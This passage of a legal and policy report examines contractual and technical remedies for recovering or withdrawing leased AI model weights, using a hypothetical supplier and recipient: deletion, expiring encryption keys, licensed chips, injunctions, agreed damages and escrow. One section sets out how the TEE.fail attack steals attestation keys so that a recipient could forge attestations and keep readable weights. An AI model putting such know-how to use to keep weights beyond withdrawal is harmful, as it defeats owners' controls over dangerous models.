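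Ordinary cloud contracts generally let departing customers take everything with them. Amazon's standard customer agreement allows 30 days to retrieve content after most terminations, but not when Amazon ends the contract for the customer's breach. The European Union's Data Act gives customers who switch cloud providers at least 30 days to retrieve their data. A lease with safety conditions should treat the recipient's business records differently from model weights. The owner can return the records at once, but it may need to hold the weights until someone decides whether the recipient broke the conditions.

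### Getting weights back

Returning a file doesn't remove it from the computer that sent it, so Northmere's contract should require Calder to delete every copy of the weights within a few days of revocation, including compressed versions, backups and copies on employees' laptops. If Calder has always stored the weights encrypted, it can destroy the key, which immediately makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten ones. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

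Suppliers usually ask for a certificate of deletion. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes guidance on wiping storage devices, with a sample certificate that records the device's serial number, the method and the name of the person responsible. A completed certificate is decent evidence that the device was wiped, but it doesn't cover any disk Calder left off the list, and Calder can't prove that it listed them all.

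Facebook relied on certificates of this kind after discovering in 2015 that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It demanded that the data be deleted and obtained written assurances that it had been. In March 2018, newspapers reported that copies still existed. The assurances had helped keep the matter closed for more than two years, which probably left Facebook's users worse off.

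An assessor can get stronger evidence than a certificate by watching the deletion and comparing it with Calder's monthly lists and access records. If the lists show nine copies and Calder deletes eight, the assessor knows to ask for the ninth. The assessor may still miss a tenth copy that Calder kept secret.

Modified models need their own rules:

- **Fine-tuned models** contain most of what Northmere supplied, so Calder should delete them along with the original. They may also contain traces of its clients' confidential designs, which is a good reason not to hand them to Northmere.
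- **Adapters** are small files of changes that work only with the original weights. Calder could fairly argue that an adapter contains none of Northmere's numbers, so the contract has to name them. An adapter that survives would work again with any leaked copy of the model.
- **Distilled models** have learned from the original's answers. Comparing files won't identify them, because they needn't share any of the original's numbers, so an assessor would have to examine Calder's training records.

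Calder should be allowed to keep its own training data and test results, which would let its research group repeat much of the work on another model. The researchers would then lose less by deleting the model and have less reason to hide a copy.

A duty to delete a model has little effect once the model is public. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025, and that its users increasingly publish modified versions. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use.

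When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2, it removed only its own copy from Hugging Face. Gagnon and colleagues explain that the open licence still let other people share the model and modified versions of it. Microsoft therefore had a weaker basis for takedown notices than Meta had after the LLaMA leak, because Meta had never permitted public sharing. Deleting the official copy at least warned anyone who looked into the model's origin, but running the missing toxicity test before release would have been an easier remedy.

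### Weights that stop working without a key

A supplier that delivers encrypted weights, and releases the key only to a chip that has attested to running approved software, can also make the key expire. For example, Northmere might send a key valid for 48 hours to the sealed area of Calder's processor. Unless Northmere renews the key within that time, software in the sealed area erases both the key and the decrypted weights.

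To withdraw the model, Northmere stops renewing the key, and Calder is left with encrypted files it can't use. A shorter renewal period makes withdrawal faster, but a brief fault at Northmere could then stop Calder's work. A short grace period would cover most faults. An independent body could hold a spare key in case Northmere goes out of business.

The main components are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 processor, announced in 2022, can run software in a protected mode, and large cloud companies rent out machines that use it. Most customers want this mode to hide their data from the cloud company, whereas Northmere would use it to hide the weights from the customer. Gomes lists this protection among defences against model theft but treats large-scale attestation as an unsolved problem.

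The method suits a team that only needs the model's answers. It suits Calder's research group less well, because Northmere has to approve every tool that accesses the decrypted weights, and each tool has to run inside the sealed area. If Northmere approves a tool that can export the weights, the seal no longer protects them.

Security flaws are a more serious objection. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from software running in the protected area of AMD processors. They also extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and showed that these keys could be used to defeat the protection on Nvidia's chips as well. With a stolen attestation key, Calder could send Northmere a forged attestation and obtain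 a readable copy of the weights that it could still use after the expiry date.

The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against attackers who have it. That limit is tolerable if a cloud company holds the machines, because it has little reason to attack a supplier it does business with. It matters far more if Calder holds them, because the encryption is meant to keep Calder out. For its most dangerous models, Northmere should insist that the servers stay in a third party's data centre, even if it trusts the encryption.

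### Chips that need a renewed licence

The same principle could give a chip seller some control after a sale. Under a proposal called offline licensing, a processor needs a valid licence, signed by its maker or a regulator, that covers a set amount of work. The processor tracks how much of that work it has done, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. The owner can load the next licence from a file, so the processor needs no internet connection. The seller withdraws access by not issuing another licence.

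These designs attract interest largely because of smuggling, since refusing the next order comes too late to stop the use of chips already smuggled. Gomes cites a US case in which a network used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in about eight months. A smuggler could also falsify papers for a chip that expires, but the buyer would soon need a licence that the maker won't issue.

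No leading AI processor on general sale appears to require such a licence. Nvidia's software for sharing processors between users slows down without a valid licence, but this controls the software, not the chip. FlexHEG, a more ambitious design, would add a tamper-resistant module to check whether a processor is following agreed rules, but it is still at the research stage. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their processors, reportedly including which country they are in. The software cannot turn the processors off.

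Nvidia opposes going further. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a control built into a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

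Nvidia's concern about buyers' trust is well founded, although the company also has an interest in selling chips without restrictions. Days before Reber's article, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 processor. Nvidia denied the allegation. A hospital or foreign government would have good reason to hesitate before depending on machines that an American company could allow to stop working.

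Security is a stronger argument against a remote off switch than against an expiring licence. Someone who stole the secret code for an off switch could disable many data centres at once, while someone who stole the key for signing licences could only keep chips running that should have stopped. But if the maker went bankrupt, lost the key or received a government order not to renew, every chip that depends on it would stop as its licence expired. A supplier that wants control over hardware today can get it much more simply by leasing the chips instead of selling them.

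### When a judge will order a stop or deletion

Northmere may need a court order if Calder refuses to delete its copies. American judges decide whether to grant a permanent injunction by applying four factors from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). In that patent case, the Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's view that the winner should almost always get an injunction. The winner must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest.

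Northmere would have a good case on irreparable harm if the weights are secret and Calder may spread them, because money can't make them secret again. Waiting six months to sue would weaken that case, since a judge would doubt the urgency. A contract can state that any breach causes irreparable harm, but many courts treat such clauses as evidence at most. If the contract also sets a price for a leak, Calder will argue that money is an adequate remedy, so the contract should state that payment doesn't replace an injunction.

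Northmere is more likely to satisfy the last two factors if it asks for a narrow order. Deleting one copy on an unlisted machine would hardly affect Calder, but having to stop using the model altogether might close a whole department. Danger to outsiders counts towards the public interest, even though contract damages mostly don't account for it. Northmere must still show that it would be harmed itself.

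English courts also ask whether money would be enough, but they more readily enforce a clear promise not to do something. "Calder shall not use the model after revocation" is therefore easier to enforce than a general duty to cooperate. Breaking an injunction is contempt of court, punishable by fines or prison. In the United States, an injunction also binds anyone who receives notice of it and helps Calder break it, such as a hosting company.

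| Order | What the supplier must show | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order (US) | Immediate harm that can't be undone | Hours or days; without notice to the recipient, it lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it |
| Seizure without warning under the US trade secrets statute | Extraordinary circumstances, such as a recipient likely to hide or destroy the files | Days, with a hearing within a week of the order |
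| Interim order from an emergency arbitrator (International Chamber of Commerce rules) | A need too urgent to wait for the full tribunal | About two weeks after the arbitrator receives the file |
| Preliminary or interim injunction | A strong enough case, and harm that can't wait for trial | Weeks to a few months |
| Final injunction or specific performance | The breach, and why money isn't enough | Often more than a year |

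A supplier that obtains a temporary order may have to compensate the recipient if the order turns out to have been wrong. American courts usually require the supplier to provide security for this, and English courts usually require it to promise compensation. If suspending Calder's access could cost Calder millions, Northmere has to be able to cover that sum.

A recipient can also ask a court to block a withdrawal. During the 1973 oil crisis, a supplier tried to end its contract with a chain of petrol stations, which was unlikely to find petrol elsewhere. In *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum* (1974), an English judge ordered the supplier to continue deliveries temporarily, because the chain might otherwise have gone out of business. Calder could make a similar argument if no other model can do its work, though a judge would be reluctant to order continued access if Northmere has evidence of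 real danger.

Specific performance suits a task that Calder can complete, such as deleting listed files in front of an assessor. Courts are more reluctant to supervise conduct for years. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because the parties might have kept returning to court to argue about compliance. A duty to "maintain good security" could lead to the same repeated disputes. A judge is more likely to enforce a duty to send a list every month.

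Rescission, which undoes the contract from the beginning, is available if Calder obtained the model by deceit. Calder can't return the answers it has used or the experience it gained, so a court would probably put a value on them and deduct it from the fees Northmere refunds. English courts can award damages instead of rescission if the false statement was not fraudulent. Northmere must act soon after discovering the lie, because continuing to accept payment may count as affirming the contract.

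### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models or algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica required the company to destroy the Facebook data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. The company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted a similar order in 2022 over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted one in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

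These orders show that an American authority can make a company give up a trained model, even one the company built at its own expense. That helps Northmere argue that Calder should have to delete its fine-tuned models as well as the original files. But the FTC was enforcing a statute on consumers' behalf, and most of the companies settled. A judge hearing Northmere's private contract claim would have no duty to follow those settlements.

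The models were also far smaller than a frontier model, and as far as anyone knows they hadn't spread beyond the companies and their contractors. The FTC still had to rely largely on written statements confirming the deletion. These statements carry more weight than an ordinary certificate because a company that violates an FTC order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But the FTC is no better able than Northmere to find a hidden copy.

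## Making a money remedy work

Suppose the subcontractor in the invented case had a full copy of the weights, and a criminal gang stole it from the unlisted machine and used it to attack three hospitals. The hospitals lose $40 million in cancelled operations and ruined computer systems. Northmere spends $400,000 on investigators, lawyers and warnings to other customers. It also loses about $100,000 in licence fees for the 18 days the subcontractor used the model. It suspects the leak has also cost it sales, but can't show how many.

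Contract damages compensate Northmere only for its own losses, so Calder would owe it about $500,000, little more than 1% of the total harm. Northmere may not recover even all of its own losses. American courts don't award damages for losses that the other side had no reason to foresee, or that the evidence can't establish with reasonable certainty, according to the rules quoted in *An Austrian Perspective on Liquidated Damages* (Wang, 2012). They generally add punitive damages only if the breach was also a separate wrong, such as fraud. A regulator can impose a fine without having lost anything, but a private supplier can't.

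The hospitals could sue Calder for negligence. They would have to show that the gang used Calder's copy and that Calder owed them a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. The contract can help by giving victims a direct claim. An English statute of 1999 lets the parties give an identifiable class of outsiders the right to enforce a term, and American courts recognise similar rights for people the parties meant to benefit. Calder would want a limit, since it can't predict how many victims there might be. It might agree to pay proven claims up to a total of $10 million.

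An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses, here the amounts Northmere has to pay to others. If the hospitals sue Northmere and win, Calder reimburses it. The contract should define those losses broadly. Bridge and colleagues define "Losses" to include claims, damages, fines, penalties and reasonable lawyers' fees, and their definition would suit a supplier equally well. However, this kind of indemnity covers only what Northmere itself owes, so if the hospitals have no claim against Northmere, Calder pays nothing for their harm.

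### Sums agreed in advance

Liquidated damages are a sum that the contract fixes in advance for a stated breach. If the contract provides for them, Northmere has to prove the breach but not the amount of its loss. American and English courts both refuse to enforce a sum they consider a penalty, but English courts give suppliers more room to protect interests that are hard to price.

Many American courts follow section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law. As the Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quotes it, the sum must be "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual loss" and of the difficulty of proving that loss. The relevant loss is the supplier's, so Northmere can't simply add the hospitals' $40 million. But it can include what an attack on hospitals would probably cost Northmere in legal claims and lost customers.

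The U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions* takes a similar test from *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), which required a fair and reasonable attempt to fix compensation for an anticipated loss. In that case, a seller of dried eggs missed a deadline for having them inspected, but the eggs were ready by the time the government wanted them shipped. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreed sum because missing the inspection deadline alone could not have caused the government any loss. An agreed sum for a late safety report is open to the same objection if the delay made no difference.

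The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). It held that a sum is a penalty if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it can't be a wish to punish. Makdessi had sold a large stake in his advertising group and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, he would lose later instalments of the price if he broke that promise, and the court upheld that term. In another appeal decided with his, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing spaces for other shoppers.

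Two older cases that the UK Supreme Court discussed are even closer to Northmere's position. In *Clydebank* (1904), shipbuilders had agreed to pay £500 for each week's delay in delivering warships to Spain. They argued that warships earn no money, so Spain had lost nothing, but the House of Lords enforced the sum. In *Dunlop* (1915), a garage owed £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price. One such sale cost the manufacturer almost nothing, but widespread undercutting would have damaged its distribution system. Northmere can likewise argue that one shared copy may cost it little, but that tolerating such copies would leave it unable to control who uses its model.

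English law also starts with a strong presumption that parties who negotiate a contract with proper advice and similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. It is less clear whether a private company has a legitimate interest in protecting strangers for their own sake. Northmere should therefore record in the contract how a recipient's misuse would harm Northmere, for instance by making governments and insurers unwilling to deal with it.

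### A graded schedule for Calder

Suppose Calder pays Northmere $4 million a year, of which $2 million is for the copy of the weights. Their lawyers might agree on this clause:

> Calder shall pay Northmere:
>
> (a) $20,000 for each day that an incident report is late, for up to 30 days;
>
> (b) $150,000 for each unlisted machine on which Calder keeps a copy of the weights;
>
> (c) $4 million if Calder gives an outsider a copy of the weights.
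>
> Calder owes nothing under (a) for an incident that Northmere already knew about. If the same copy falls under both (b) and (c), Calder pays only the sum in (c).

Northmere should calculate each sum before signing and keep the calculation, because a court will judge the sum largely by what the parties could foresee when they signed.

| Breach | Northmere's forecast of its own loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|
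| Late incident report | Investigators on standby ($12,000) and extra monitoring of other customers ($8,000) | $20,000 a day |
| Weights on an unlisted machine | Inspection ($90,000), new keys and passwords ($40,000) and staff time ($20,000) | $150,000 a machine |
| Weights given to an outsider | Investigation, lawyers and warnings ($400,000), a year's licence fee ($2 million) and a 10% chance of losing $16 million in sales if the copy spreads ($1.6 million) | $4 million |

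In the hypothetical case, Calder would owe $4 million for the onward transfer. Its late report would cost another $20,000 if only its security team's knowledge counts, or $300,000 for 15 days if the manager's knowledge also counts.

Calder is most likely to challenge the $4 million sum. It could argue that a small subcontractor would never have paid $2 million for a licence, and that the same sum applies whether a file is deleted the same day or leaked publicly. Northmere could answer the second point by agreeing to take $400,000 if the assessor confirms that nobody opened the copy.

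The schedule sets no sum for sharing an API key. Northmere could calculate its loss from its logs of the subcontractor's use of the model and the price list. Some American courts reject an agreed sum where the loss is easy to calculate, so Northmere is better off claiming ordinary damages for the key.

A simpler clause might charge Calder $4 million for any breach, which would make a monthly list sent one day late as expensive as a leak. *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.* (1985), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, shows why a court might not enforce that clause. Carborundum had promised to send Lake River 22,500 tons of abrasive powder for bagging but sent only 12,000. The contract required Carborundum to pay the bagging price for the missing tons, a further $241,000, even though Lake River had saved most of the cost of bagging them. The judges held that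 this was a penalty because a single sum for breaches that plainly differ in gravity isn't a reasonable attempt to estimate damages.

In England, a single sum for breaches of varying gravity is only presumed to be a penalty, and *Dunlop* shows that a supplier can overcome that presumption. If the supplier fails, the court refuses to enforce the clause rather than reducing the sum to a reasonable figure, and Northmere would again have to prove its $500,000, even after a serious leak. Courts in some other countries, including France, can reduce an excessive sum.

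Describing the $4 million as a price for sharing a copy would be a serious mistake in a safety condition, because it would give Calder permission to share the weights with anyone it likes. A drafter might use this wording to try to avoid the penalty rule, which in England applies only to sums payable on a breach, although courts look at the substance of a term and not its label.

Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the *Lake River* decision, doubted that courts should protect large companies from penalties they had agreed to, since agreeing to a penalty can make a company's promise more believable. He also gave the opposing argument that some breaches leave everyone better off. If a breach costs the supplier $12,000 and earns the other party $20,000, the other party can pay full compensation and still gain $8,000. A $25,000 penalty would prevent that. This argument assumes that the supplier bears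 all the harm. If the breach also costs a hospital $1 million, fully compensating the supplier does not cover the hospital's loss. The case for enforcing a high sum is therefore stronger for safety conditions than for the *Lake River* contract, which dealt with bagging abrasive powder.

Even $4 million may not deter Calder. If Northmere would discover only one transfer in four, Calder's expected bill is $1 million, which is less than the $2 million it saves by not buying the subcontractor a licence. At that rate of detection, the sum would have to exceed $8 million. An American court might well call the increase a penalty, since Northmere's loss from a breach doesn't depend on its chance of discovering it. English law is more tolerant, because a sum meant to deter isn't automatically a penalty. Improving detection through access records and marked copies would be safer. Once Northmere can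 discover more than half of all transfers, $4 million is enough to outweigh the saving.

### Taking the recipient's profit

Courts can occasionally make a recipient surrender what it gained from a breach, even if the supplier lost nothing. The leading English example is the House of Lords' *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000). George Blake, a former British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published his memoirs, breaking a written promise not to disclose official information. The information was no longer secret, so the government couldn't show a financial loss. The court still awarded it a sum equal to the royalties his publisher owed him, about £90,000.

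The House of Lords limited this remedy to exceptional cases where damages, an injunction and specific performance are all inadequate. A useful guide is whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the defendant's profitable activity. A cynical, deliberate breach isn't enough by itself. Blake's promise resembled a duty of loyalty, and the court thought intelligence officers should have no financial reason to break such a promise. Northmere could argue that nobody should have a financial reason to leak a dangerous model either, but Calder is a commercial customer, not an intelligence officer.

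Northmere could more realistically seek payment for the value of the permission that Calder never obtained. In *Wrotham Park* (1974), a developer built houses in breach of a covenant without reducing the value of the neighbouring estate. The judge awarded 5% of the developer's expected profit, as the price it might have paid for permission. The UK Supreme Court narrowed this approach in *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), but accepted that it can apply to confidentiality agreements. That is another good reason to make the ban on sharing weights a duty of confidence. However, Northmere would never have sold permission to share a dangerous model with an unchecked outsider, so the court would be pricing a bargain that neither side would have made.

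American law states the principle more broadly. Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (3d) Restitution 36, 38 and 39*, lets the victim of a deliberate breach claim the profit from it if damages would be inadequate, which usually means they wouldn't buy an equivalent performance elsewhere. Northmere could argue this about secrecy, which money can't restore. The profit includes money saved by the breach. If Calder deliberately skipped $600,000 of security work, Northmere could claim that saving without waiting for a theft, but it couldn't also claim damages for the same breach.

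Section 39 is not binding law, and the best-known decision to rely on it has unusual facts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *State of Kansas v. States of Nebraska and Colorado* (2015), Nebraska had taken about 17% more than its agreed share of a river. Kansas lost $3.7 million, but the water was worth much more to farmers in Nebraska. The court awarded Kansas its loss plus $1.8 million of Nebraska's gain. Nebraska objected that it had not broken the agreement deliberately, but the court found it enough that Nebraska had "recklessly gambled" with Kansas's rights.

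That reasoning would fit a recipient that neglects security and hopes nothing goes wrong. But the agreement between the states was also a federal law, so the court had wider powers than it would over a private contract. Smith, in *The Supreme Court's New Equity*, describes surrender of profits for breach of contract as quite controversial, and notes that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately just to attack the Restatement for endorsing it. Northmere should use this remedy to supplement the agreed sums, not to replace them.

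### Making sure the money is there

Winning $4 million is of little use if Calder can't pay. A recipient may also sign through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The supplier can require someone else to hold the money or promise to pay it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | What Northmere must prove | How a liability cap can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Calder | A loss that the indemnity covers | Calder owes nothing above the cap |
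| Escrow | A bank or other neutral agent | Whatever the release terms require | The agent returns anything above the cap |
| On-demand bond | The bank that issued it | Only that its demand meets the stated terms | The bank pays, but Calder may sue to recover the excess |
| Conditional bond | An insurer or other surety | The breach and usually the loss | The surety owes no more than Calder |
| Parent guarantee | Calder's parent company | Calder's breach and the amount it owes | The parent normally shares Calder's cap |
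| Liability insurance | The insurer | Calder's liability for an insured event | The insurer covers only what Calder owes, up to the policy limit |

Escrow gives the supplier the strongest position. Calder deposits the money with a neutral agent when the contract begins, and the agent releases it under agreed rules. In 2018 the American government required ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, to place $400 million in escrow. Here, the rules could require the agent to pay Northmere once the independent assessor certifies that an outsider has the weights. If the parties set the account up properly, it should also keep the money away from Calder's other creditors.

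The rule against penalties still applies to the deposit. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that a forfeited deposit can be a penalty, and cited a Jamaican land sale in which the seller couldn't keep a 25% deposit because 10% was customary. The amount in escrow should therefore match the schedule. Calder will also object to leaving $4 million idle for years.

A bond costs the recipient less at the outset, because it pays a bank or surety an annual fee in return for a promise to pay. At 2%, a $4 million bond would cost Calder $80,000 a year. With an on-demand bond, the bank pays when it receives a demand in the agreed form and doesn't investigate the dispute. American companies often use a standby letter of credit for the same purpose. English courts will stop payment only in narrow circumstances, chiefly clear fraud. Northmere could therefore abuse an on-demand bond during a quarrel about fees,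 so Calder should insist that any demand include the assessor's certificate. Under a conditional bond, Northmere has to prove its case before the surety pays, which protects Calder better but may take as long as suing Calder.

A parent guarantee costs almost nothing to set up and gives the parent company a reason to supervise its subsidiary, but the guarantee is worth only what the parent can pay. In English law, a significant change to the main contract can release a guarantor that didn't agree to it. Since safety conditions need frequent updating, the guarantee should state that it covers later amendments.

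Insurance is the most plausible source of a sum like the hospitals' $40 million. Liability insurance can also pay victims, whereas an agreed sum goes to Northmere unless the contract directs it elsewhere. An insurer may inspect Calder's security before offering cover and charge more if it is poor. But policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and sums owed only because of a contract, which would include most of Northmere's schedule. Insurers are also becoming wary of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. Northmere should read the policy, because a certificate of insurance rarely shows every exclusion.

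A liability cap can greatly reduce what Northmere recovers. Software contracts commonly limit each side's total liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If the leak happened three months into the contract, Calder would have paid $1 million, so the cap would reduce Northmere's $4.02 million claim to $1 million. The cap would also limit an indemnity for the hospitals' claims to $1 million. A separate clause excluding "indirect or consequential loss" could prevent Northmere from recovering its lost sales.

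Courts will only sometimes set aside a cap on liability. In New York, a company generally can't use one to limit its liability for gross negligence. English courts will usually enforce a clear cap even when the breach was deliberate, though not to protect a party from its own fraud. The contract should therefore state that the ordinary cap doesn't apply to the agreed sums, the indemnity or the surrender of profits. Calder is unlikely to accept unlimited liability, but it might accept a separate cap of, say, $25 million for safety breaches and buy insurance to match.

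### Collecting abroad: Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports that the UAE's national security adviser oversees G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was to join its board. Microsoft (2024) described a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between the two companies, which they drew up in close consultation with the American and UAE governments. It gave both governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI. The companies also committed to comply with American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI.

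Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42, enforced through arbitration in London. The amounts and the breaches that trigger them are not public. Much depends on the detailed wording, because the published promise to apply "world-class best practices" would be hard to enforce by itself. The outsiders' harm problem also applies here, because if G42 let a hostile state use American technology, most of the harm would fall on the United States, not on Microsoft. But Microsoft would have a strong legitimate interest of its own, since it needs American export licences to send advanced chips to the UAE.

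Microsoft's stake in G42 complicates enforcement because any large penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's own investment and strain a partnership that had grown much larger by the start of 2026. In March 2025, the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a cloud system to run government services. In November 2025, Microsoft said its investment and spending in the UAE would reach $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. Neither company appears to have announced a penalty, an arbitration or any change to the assurance agreement, so the reported power remains untested in public.

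Arbitration makes sense when the recipient's assets are abroad. More than 170 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the UAE, have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Their courts must generally enforce an arbitration award made in another member country. They can't rehear the whole case, and can refuse enforcement only on limited grounds, such as a lack of proper notice, a decision on matters the parties never submitted to arbitration, or a conflict with the enforcing country's public policy.

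No treaty on court judgments has reach comparable to that of the New York Convention on arbitration awards. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 applies in most of the European Union and, since July 2025, in the United Kingdom, but the United States has signed and not ratified it. A supplier with an American judgment therefore has to rely on the local law of each country where the recipient has assets, and some courts may refuse to enforce the judgment. Microsoft could use a London arbitration award to pursue G42's assets in the UAE or any other New York Convention country under broadly similar rules.

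A supplier that wins an award still has to find assets to collect it from, and the recipient can move its money while the arbitration continues. If Calder's parent were abroad, Northmere should ask for both an arbitration clause and an on-demand bond from a bank in Northmere's own country. The bank could then pay within days of the assessor's certificate, and any arbitration would decide whether Northmere had to return the money.

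## Choosing between unwinding and money

After the leak, Northmere can demand the agreed $4 million and let Calder keep using the model. Or it can unwind the transfer, restoring the earlier position as far as possible by ending Calder's access, making Calder delete its copies and settling what each side owes. The contract may allow both remedies, but together they could be excessive for an honest mistake and still might not have deterred a deliberate leak.

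### Rights that need consent and rights that have a price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers the standard way to describe this choice. Under a "property rule", anyone who wants a right has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a "liability rule", someone may take or destroy the right without the holder's consent if they pay the value set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would have asked for more.

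The same right can have both kinds of protection. In one of their examples, a neighbour who wants a man's house has to persuade him to sell, but the government can take it for public use and pay compensation. Northmere's ban on sharing the weights is similar. If a judge will order Calder to stop, or Northmere can revoke its access, Calder needs Northmere's consent to share a copy. If Northmere can only claim damages, Calder can in effect buy the right to share by paying them. Damages agreed in advance fall between the two, because Calder can still breach and pay, but Northmere helped set the price.

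Calabresi and Melamed add a third category, the inalienable right, which the holder may not sell even to a willing buyer. Some export controls work like this, since a supplier's consent doesn't make a forbidden sale lawful. This rule makes sense where most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Northmere might sell Calder permission to share a dangerous model for far less than the cost of the damage the model could do to hospitals.

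Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* recommends property rules for rights that are hard to value in advance and cost little to bargain over, and liability rules for rights whose value is clearer but that cost more to bargain over. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that a liability rule is attractive because someone who values a right more than its holder does can take it and pay, without a negotiation that might cost more than it is worth.

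Northmere and Calder already have a contract and a named contact on each side, so Calder can easily ask permission to add a subcontractor. The harm from a leak is also very hard to price. Both facts favour a property rule for the weights. A fixed charge is a sensible remedy for a late incident report, though, because the parties have estimated the cost of lateness at $20,000 a day and Calder can't always know beforehand that a report will be late.

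A property rule fails if anyone who ignores it only has to pay the price. Calabresi and Melamed argue that if thieves only had to pay what the stolen goods were worth, anyone could take anything at its market value, so criminal penalties have to add to that amount. A supplier that wants its ban respected likewise needs a remedy that leaves the recipient worse off than if it had asked permission.

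### The case for each remedy

A money remedy lets useful work continue. Calder's engineers may depend on the model for designs that have nothing to do with the leak, and Calder's clients have done nothing wrong. The amount is also easy to scale, from $20,000 for a report that is a day late to $4 million for a leaked copy. If the assessor later finds that Calder was innocent, Northmere can repay the money with interest, but it can't undo a missed product launch. A money remedy is also available when the supplier has nothing it can switch off.

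Withdrawal is better than a payment at stopping harm that hasn't happened yet. If someone is using Calder's account to attack a hospital, a payment next year won't protect the patients there now. Nobody has to put a price on a death before closing the account, and it doesn't matter whether Calder could pay damages. Withdrawal also works on a recipient rich enough to treat any realistic penalty as a business expense.

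Unwinding can make matters worse if the recipient has a full copy of the weights. Suppose Northmere stops supporting the model and Calder responds by no longer sending its monthly lists. Northmere then knows less about the weights, and Calder may miss a security fix that would have protected the weights. If the breach was careless and Calder reported it, Northmere may do better to charge the agreed sum, supervise the deletion of the stray copy and keep providing support.

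### Calculating what deters a breach

A remedy that comes too late to prevent one breach can still discourage the next, if recipients expect to lose more than they gain. Let *G* be the recipient's gain from a breach and *p* the chance that the supplier detects it. *M* is the sum payable. *A* is the amount the supplier could actually collect, including any escrow, bond or guarantee. Money deters if

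*p* × min(*M*, *A*) ≥ *G*

where min(*M*, *A*) means the smaller of the two amounts. Raising the penalty above what the supplier can collect therefore adds nothing.

For withdrawal, let *W* be the value to the recipient of its remaining access, and *r* the share of that value the supplier can really take away. Withdrawal deters if

*p* × *r* × *W* ≥ *G*

Suppose a large software company could make $200 million by secretly reselling access to a model, and the supplier has a one-in-four chance of finding out. The supplier could collect at most $300 million from the company, whose remaining access is worth $1 billion to it. If the company uses an API, the supplier can withdraw all of that value, so *r* is 1. If the company has a full copy of the weights, the supplier can withdraw only support and future versions, which are worth a tenth of the total, so *r* is 0.1.

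At that detection rate, the payment would have to be $800 million ($200 million divided by 0.25), $500 million more than the supplier could collect.

| Remedy | Calculation | Expected loss | Enough to deter a $200m gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money alone | 0.25 × $300m | $75m | No |
| Withdrawal of API access | 0.25 × 1 × $1bn | $250m | Yes |
| Withdrawal of support for a full copy | 0.25 × 0.1 × $1bn | $25m | No |
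| Money and withdrawal of support for a full copy | $75m + $25m | $100m | No |

For the full copy, the two remedies together reach $200 million only if the chance of detection doubles to 0.5 or, with detection unchanged, the money the supplier can collect more than doubles to $700 million. The second option would also require a higher agreed sum, which is more likely to be unenforceable as a penalty.

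Adding the two losses assumes that withdrawal doesn't reduce what the supplier can collect. If the model supports most of the recipient's business, cutting it off may bankrupt the company that owes the money. Escrow protects the supplier from that risk.

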